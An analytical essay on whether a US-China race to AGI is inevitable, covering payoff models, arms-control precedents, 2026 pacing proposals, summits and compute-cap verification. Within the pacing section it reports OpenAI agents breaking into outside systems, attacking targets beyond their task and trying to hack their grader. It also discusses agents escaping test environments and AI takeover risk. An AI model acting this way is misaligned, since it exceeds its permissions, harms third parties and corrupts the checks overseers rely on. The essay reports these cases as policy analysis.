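A race to AGI is inevitable only if each country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. That holds if winning brings lasting dominance and racing is fairly safe. If racing is likely to end in disaster, each country may do better to hold back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

### The case that nobody can stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He illustrates the military advantage at stake with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated a large, entrenched Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military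 progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it could gain by getting there first. He also thinks a treaty would be too tempting to break. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since the first country to cheat would have the only bombs. He thinks a halt to AI would be unstable for the same reason. He favours a deal with China, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) points out that he is an AI investor, so he could profit from the build-up he recommends.

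Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to a similar conclusion more reluctantly in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that a law can bind every American company, so each can take precautions knowing that its competitors must do so too. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China, which are in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He expected them to race "by default", and thought treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought only very strong evidence that AI threatened civilisation could persuade both to stop, and said that people who want a pause should first produce that evidence.

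*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument in a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ measures how much a country minds its rival's strength. A country that slows down alone always becomes less secure, so both reduce safety work to the minimum. If ψ is greater than 1, two equally capable countries would both be more secure if both slowed down, but neither has a reason to slow down first. However, the formula has no term for disaster, so racing is advantageous by assumption. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one, so the formula would not suit a government that thought both were close.

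### How the answer depends on the payoffs

A simple example shows how much the danger matters. Each country chooses to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

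Suppose that racing alone has a probability q of ending in a disaster worth 0, and that nothing else changes. Its expected value falls from 5 to 5 × (1 − q). If q is above 20%, this is less than 4, so holding back is better if the rival also holds back, though racing is still better if the rival races. This makes the game a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt that Jervis uses to explain the security dilemma.

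How much trust a country needs depends on q. If q is 40%, racing alone is worth 3. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth

3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least two thirds. If q is 50%, the minimum p falls to 57%.

The assumption that only racing alone is dangerous may seem odd. If a race between both countries also has a 40% chance of disaster, the value of racing together falls from 2 to 1.2, and the trust required falls to about 55%. Some trust is still necessary because 1.2 is more than the 0 a country gets by holding back while the other races.

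A country can hold back without trusting its rival if losing the race is bearable. Suppose that losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 2.5. With a 40% chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster, holding back alone is worth 1.5. That is more than the 1.2 from racing as well, so holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does. People who disagree about whether the race is inevitable therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous racing is and how bad losing is. The outcome depends on trust only when racing is dangerous and losing is very bad.

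### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

*Against racing to AGI* identifies four beliefs behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four and argue that racing is still too dangerous. Even if the alignment problem were solved, a small group could misuse an obedient AGI, a frightened rival could start a war, and people could gradually hand power to machines because their competitors were doing so. The remedies for these dangers include laws and treaties, which better AI cannot speed up very much. Many safety tests are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them.

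They then question whether a lead would bring dominance. If AI improves in small steps, being one step ahead may not be enough. A country might need AI at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. If it rushed through an intelligence explosion to get that far ahead, it could lose control of its AI and have no advantage.

In the paper's payoff tables, mutual restraint is worth 3 and holding back alone is worth 0. The dangers reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but with these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race. The argument would be stronger if the dangers also reduced the value of racing alone, bringing it below 3. The two authors do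 not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind the race are also reasons not to race. If a superintelligence could defeat any army, one that escaped control could defeat the army of the country that built it. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve suddenly, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which could end American democracy even if the United States beat China.

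Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. A country should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some cheating. The threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint, and would rise to one in three if that value were 4.

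The paper also explains why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose that the United States could build superintelligence now with a 10% chance of losing control. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which Washington considers as bad as losing control. Waiting is then twice as likely as racing to lead to the worst outcome, so Washington races. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision. Washington would also wait if it thought that Chinese dominance was only a quarter as bad as losing control, and that China was as likely as the United States to control its AI. The expected harm from waiting would then be 6.5% of the harm from losing control, compared with 10% for racing.

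Checking an agreement might still be hard, because inspections can expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research identifying this as the main reason arms control is rare. They expect less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project would need the largest data centres and no army or economy would depend on superintelligence yet. That looks optimistic in late 2026, when companies use huge data centres to train general models for paying customers and some openly aim for superintelligence. An inspector could struggle to tell the next commercial model from the start of a forbidden project.

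### When would a state choose to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 1 − W, and a disaster at −C, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races accepts a 15% chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. The variable σ represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, a state with a slight advantage over its rival is almost certain to win.

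Suppose that the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82%, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. Above that level, a state should pause if its rival does. If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to 18%, and pausing is worthwhile only if C is at least 8.9. The table applies the paper's formulas to two other cases.

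| Equally capable states | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they face a trust dilemma. Above the second, both pause. Pausing becomes easier when winning matters less, or when a state is less sure that a sprint would succeed.

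The thresholds differ when one state is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by dropping precautions. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. A country that is behind, as China is now, must therefore fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause.

When W is 1, C measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat. A government that sees no difference between the two has a C of 0 and will race. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses this attitude. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that he thought it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of humanity, which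 would put his C far above 8.9.

The model makes pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium would be. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them is certain to build a safe superintelligence. Under a real moratorium, neither would have one while the ban lasted. The states in the model also choose only once, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds.

Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control of AGI is seen as increasingly harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and produced some of this evidence. Public worry is also only indirect evidence of what Trump or Xi believes.

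### What if leaders do not see the danger?

All these arguments for restraint require leaders to believe that racing is dangerous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* shows why they may not. Some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to control it and dominate other countries. Others expect humanity to lose control. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without bringing either dominance or extinction. A leader who agrees with the first group sees a large prize and little danger, so racing looks best. A leader who agrees with the third has no reason to race desperately, but no reason to stop either.

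One confident government is enough to cause a race. Suppose Washington puts q at 40% in the simple example, but Beijing believes its own engineers have reduced q to 5%. Racing alone is then worth 4.75 to Beijing, more than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint, so it races whatever Washington does. Washington should then race too, because it gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back. Washington might race even if it only suspects that Beijing is this confident. If it sees a 40% chance of that, it can put the chance that Beijing holds back at 60% at most, which is below the two thirds it needs to hold back itself.

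Success in safety research could restart a race for the same reason. A country that found a secret way to control superintelligence would have a lower q and more reason to race. If it shared the method, the rival would have more reason to race too, but racing would be less likely to end in disaster.

When developers disagree about the risk, the least cautious may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would build it.

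These replies explain how a race could happen even if restraint would be better for both countries. They do not show that a race is inevitable, because new evidence can change what governments believe. For example, a serious accident might raise both governments' estimates of the danger at the same time.

### Companies do not choose as states do

Companies earn money from each improvement in their models, while states in Katzke and Futerman's argument race for a single military prize. Company owners would also bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so companies might race even when governments would not.

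Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a race is not always inevitable. In their model, two firms that care only about profits can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low, while only a slower pace is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

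The firms can slow down without a contract because each can respond to the other. When they are equally advanced, they wait for safety knowledge to catch up. If one moves ahead, the other races to close the gap, so the first gains only a brief advantage. Secrecy weakens this restraint because a firm that can hide its progress gets a larger head start before its rival reacts. Faster safety research makes a slower pace easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can improve.

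Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that counted its citizens' lives as well as lost profits would have more reason to slow down than the firms do. But Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party in power also wants to win the next election, which may favour fast growth now over national safety later. A pause that is good for the United States could therefore be against the president's interests.

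Still, a government can pass the kind of law that Amodei described, so the race among American companies is not inevitable, even if each would race without one. However, fear of China could prevent such a law from passing.

### Rivals have held back before

Countries have given up dangerous technologies while competing with one another. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons, and a 1972 international convention banned such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

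This was a failure of trust, but the United States had held back for two decades without serious harm. It had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought biological ones added little. In the simple example, this means that holding back alone was worth much more than 0. Holding back alone on AGI would not be worth that much if AGI really gave its owner a decisive advantage.

Restraint in nuclear testing was more reliable. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect explosions from a distance. They allowed underground tests to continue, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The United States stopped explosive testing altogether in 1992 and China did so in 1996, although the treaty that bans all tests has never come into force. China stopped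 even though it had carried out only 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. But both countries already had working weapons and kept them, while a halt to AI development would come before anyone had AGI.

Human cloning is a weaker precedent, because cloning a person is medically risky and widely repugnant, and it offers a state almost no military or economic benefit. Many countries banned the cloning of babies after scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has proved that a cloned child has been born. Even a strong taboo can fail to stop an individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

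Inspection is also easier for some technologies than for others. A nuclear explosion is easy to identify, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can look like one that makes weapons. General AI is at least as hard to classify as such a laboratory, and *The Manhattan Trap* describes another obstacle: inspections expose more secrets when a technology is used throughout a country's army and economy.

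The closest precedent for giving up a decisive advantage is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while America kept its bombs. Rendall and colleagues warn that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles. Rivals have sometimes held back, but the successful cases involved smaller sacrifices than stopping AI would.

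### Does calling the race inevitable help to make it so?

Predicting that the rival will race can change the outcome when the countries face a trust dilemma. In the simple example with q at 40%, a government that sees a 70% chance that its rival will hold back should hold back too. If its advisers persuade it that the chance is only 60%, it should race. The rival will see this and lower its own estimate, and the prediction will come true even if both governments preferred restraint. The prediction makes no difference if q is below 20%, because both will race anyway, and it should make none if holding back is best in every case.

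*Against racing to AGI* argues that an American sprint could convince China that it had to respond. In 2025 the paper found that the two countries were not yet in a race, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between the countries, and many of the best models had open weights. China has since restricted travel by some of its leading researchers and proposed export controls on AI. These measures bring the two countries closer to a race by the paper's criteria, though both also have other explanations.

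The prediction can also weaken caution at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules.

Some experimental evidence suggests that early hostile moves last. In the race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, though the effect was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. The researchers also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. In the model, an unsafe opening was a disadvantage only when the danger was very high. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was to always be unsafe. At 60% it was to begin unsafely and then respond to the opponent, and at 90% it was to begin safely and then respond.

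Changing American talk of an inevitable race might do little by itself, because the talk has not visibly changed China's plans and China's leaders can also see American data centres and chip controls. But mistaken suspicion can do as much harm as mistaken trust. In the simple example, a country that wrongly trusts a racing rival gets 0 instead of 2, and a country that, by racing, provokes into racing a rival that would have held back gets 2 instead of 4.

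## What have attempts to slow the race achieved?

By early December 2026, attempts to slow the race had produced an agreement to hold talks, a planned channel for AI incidents and a short delay at one American company. Neither government had accepted a limit on how fast its developers may improve their models, and neither could reliably check whether the other was keeping to one.

### The call for a slower pace

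Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, attacked other targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

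The first reason is open to dispute because Google DeepMind reported a month later that its own progress had not sped up significantly. The second has more support. Parrack lists several similar break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

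His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but that step only lets outsiders see what a company is doing, so any limit on speed would have to come from the other two.

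Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the leading company. Amodei does ask governments to make the first step compulsory, which partly answers this objection.

### How far could the United States slow down?

Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead over China. He argues that if China got ahead, its projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. If those projects succeeded despite the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

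Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model is not enough to produce drones, which also require minerals, factories and engineers. The United States could have the best model while China used AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard also sees a contradiction because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is weaker, since Amodei mentions that China could lose control of AI too. The first criticism causes a practical problem for Amodei's plan, because a country that may slow down only by the size of its lead has to know how large the lead is. Published estimates range from three to nine months and vary with the skill tested.

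Others dispute the limit for opposite reasons. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in rejecting a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

According to the formula that links compute to the lead, the effect of slower American progress depends heavily on how much Chinese developers copy. Suppose that American methods improve about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold, while compute in both countries keeps growing as before. If Chinese developers only copied American methods, and did so immediately, their progress would slow as well, and the American lead would grow from about eight months to 12. If they could improve their methods sixfold a year without American help, they would catch up in a little over two years.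 By then the United States would be eight months behind its original schedule, which is Amodei's limit.

His limit is therefore right only if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress at all. It depends on it partly, because Chinese developers distil American models but also invent their own methods, so the United States could probably slow down by somewhat more than its lead without falling behind.

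### The case that America can afford it

In an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack assumes that the safety case for pacing holds and examines whether pacing would harm American security. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute it may use, while continuing to use AI. Parrack concludes that the security risk seems acceptable because the American advantage in compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

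Part of the argument for slowing down is that haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays, and would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

The larger part concerns compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of experiments. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with less than 30% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

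A country needs compute to use AI as well as to improve it. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, so the United States can run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had already made a similar argument, using a tenfold advantage in compute.

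Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its compute when American companies could not.** Parrack calculates that each leading American laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. The AI Futures Project's older figures are less reassuring. By those, half of China's compute was 7.5% of the world's total, about as much as OpenAI had.
- **Export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly.** If China's compute doubled, the American lead would shrink by almost three months. Pacing is therefore safer if Washington can detect smuggling quickly and let its companies speed up again.
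- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Parrack's figures suggest that this would be bearable, because at equal capability the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for each Chinese attacker. That helps with work that many copies can share, such as repairing software. It helps less if one discovery, such as a way to break an important code, gives its owner the advantage.

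The compute argument is persuasive for a moderate slowdown that Washington can reverse. It is weaker for a long one, because today's nine-to-one ratio may not hold after Huawei expands production.

### What companies have promised and done

Companies have found it hard to promise restraint on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety cited that decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

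AI companies that promise restraint together take a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

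Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination in Amodei's second step. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with one another.

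On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed the outline of such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

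This is the clearest case of a call to slow down changing a developer's schedule. Six weeks is about half of the shortest estimate of the American lead over China and 15% of the longest. OpenAI and Google can continue, and Anthropic can keep refining its existing models, so frontier AI will not necessarily arrive six weeks later. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's standards inadequate for a company that is still racing to superintelligence.

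### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, but the meeting produced no known limit on its development. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), though the two governments had also met about AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Including AI in trade negotiations gives officials a regular occasion to discuss it, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks.

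Xi visited Washington later that month. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the Americans had said that the two sides agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The difference matters little for now, but a future treaty would need to define the systems it covers.

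The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not restrict what either country may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would report. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That rule could exclude an agent that escapes its test environment but does little harm, although early reports of such escapes would probably be the most useful for safety.

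The leaders also disagreed in public about how far cooperation should go. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards during his visit to the White House, while Trump resisted curbs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the visit left unresolved.

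In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. A guardrail could be anything from a promise to report accidents to a ban on certain training runs, so the phrase does not by itself limit development. The understanding they reached on military decisions at the same meeting does not limit development either.

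*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi's position sounds more favourable to a slowdown, although keeping AI under human control would not necessarily mean developing it more slowly. China also has less to lose from international rules that might restrain the country in the lead.

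It is unclear whether the two countries have met for the new AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would take place in November, but the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen may have replaced that round. The next major meeting is the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the G20 is unlikely to agree to limit AI development.

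### What it would take to check a real limit

Before two countries can check a limit, they have to agree on what to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes measuring how companies divide their compute. Each company would regularly report how much it uses to serve customers, to do safety work and to make models stronger, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models stronger from 64% to 19% and shifts most of the difference to serving customers.

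Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not expect this delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

Checking such a cap between countries starts with counting chips. A government can do some of this alone, using satellites, spies and export records. The results can be imprecise. In the satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site, the highest estimate was about four times the lowest. American export records also miss the chips that Huawei makes, so a full count would require access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. China would want similar access in the United States.

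Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while many customer requests can run on small groups of chips. Monitoring the traffic between chips could therefore reveal some forbidden training. But modern training also involves running a model many times on practice tasks, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors could ask a developer to keep records of its work, and could then rerun randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. They would need to do this without learning the model's weights or any military secrets.

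| What needs checking | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Export records and satellite estimates | Declared totals that both countries can inspect |
| Use of chips | Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Audited records that a rival government would trust |
| Conduct at data centres | No mutual inspections | Rules for access that protect secrets |
| Accidents | An agreed communication channel | A definition of an incident and a duty to report |

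A count of compute need not be perfect to slow the race. If a country accepted the 15% cap but hid a tenth of its compute and used all of the hidden part to make models stronger, it would be using 23.5% of its total compute for this work, more than one and a half times what the cap allows. That is still little more than a third of the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example, so most of the slowdown would remain. Cheating would be more dangerous if the country could also steal the models its rival had stopped improving.

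The history of arms control suggests that counting chips could begin soon after a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles in December 1987, and inspections began the following July. But the two countries had been negotiating about nuclear arms for almost two decades, and missiles are easier to identify than a forbidden use of a chip. Monitoring built into chips would take longer, because a new design usually takes two years or more and older chips would stay in use for several years after that. A reasonable guess is that a basic count would take about a year after an agreement, and trusted monitoring of use would take two to five years. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) imagines these tools coming into use only after an accident serious enough to serve as a warning.

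Choosing a limit may be harder than checking compliance with it. If each country could use 15% of its compute to make models stronger, the United States would keep its roughly nine-to-one advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Anthropic expects safety talks to go better if the United States first defends its lead in compute. Beijing would more easily accept a cap that allowed both countries the same amount of compute, but Washington would then have to give up most of the advantage that, by Parrack's argument, makes the risk of a slowdown acceptable.
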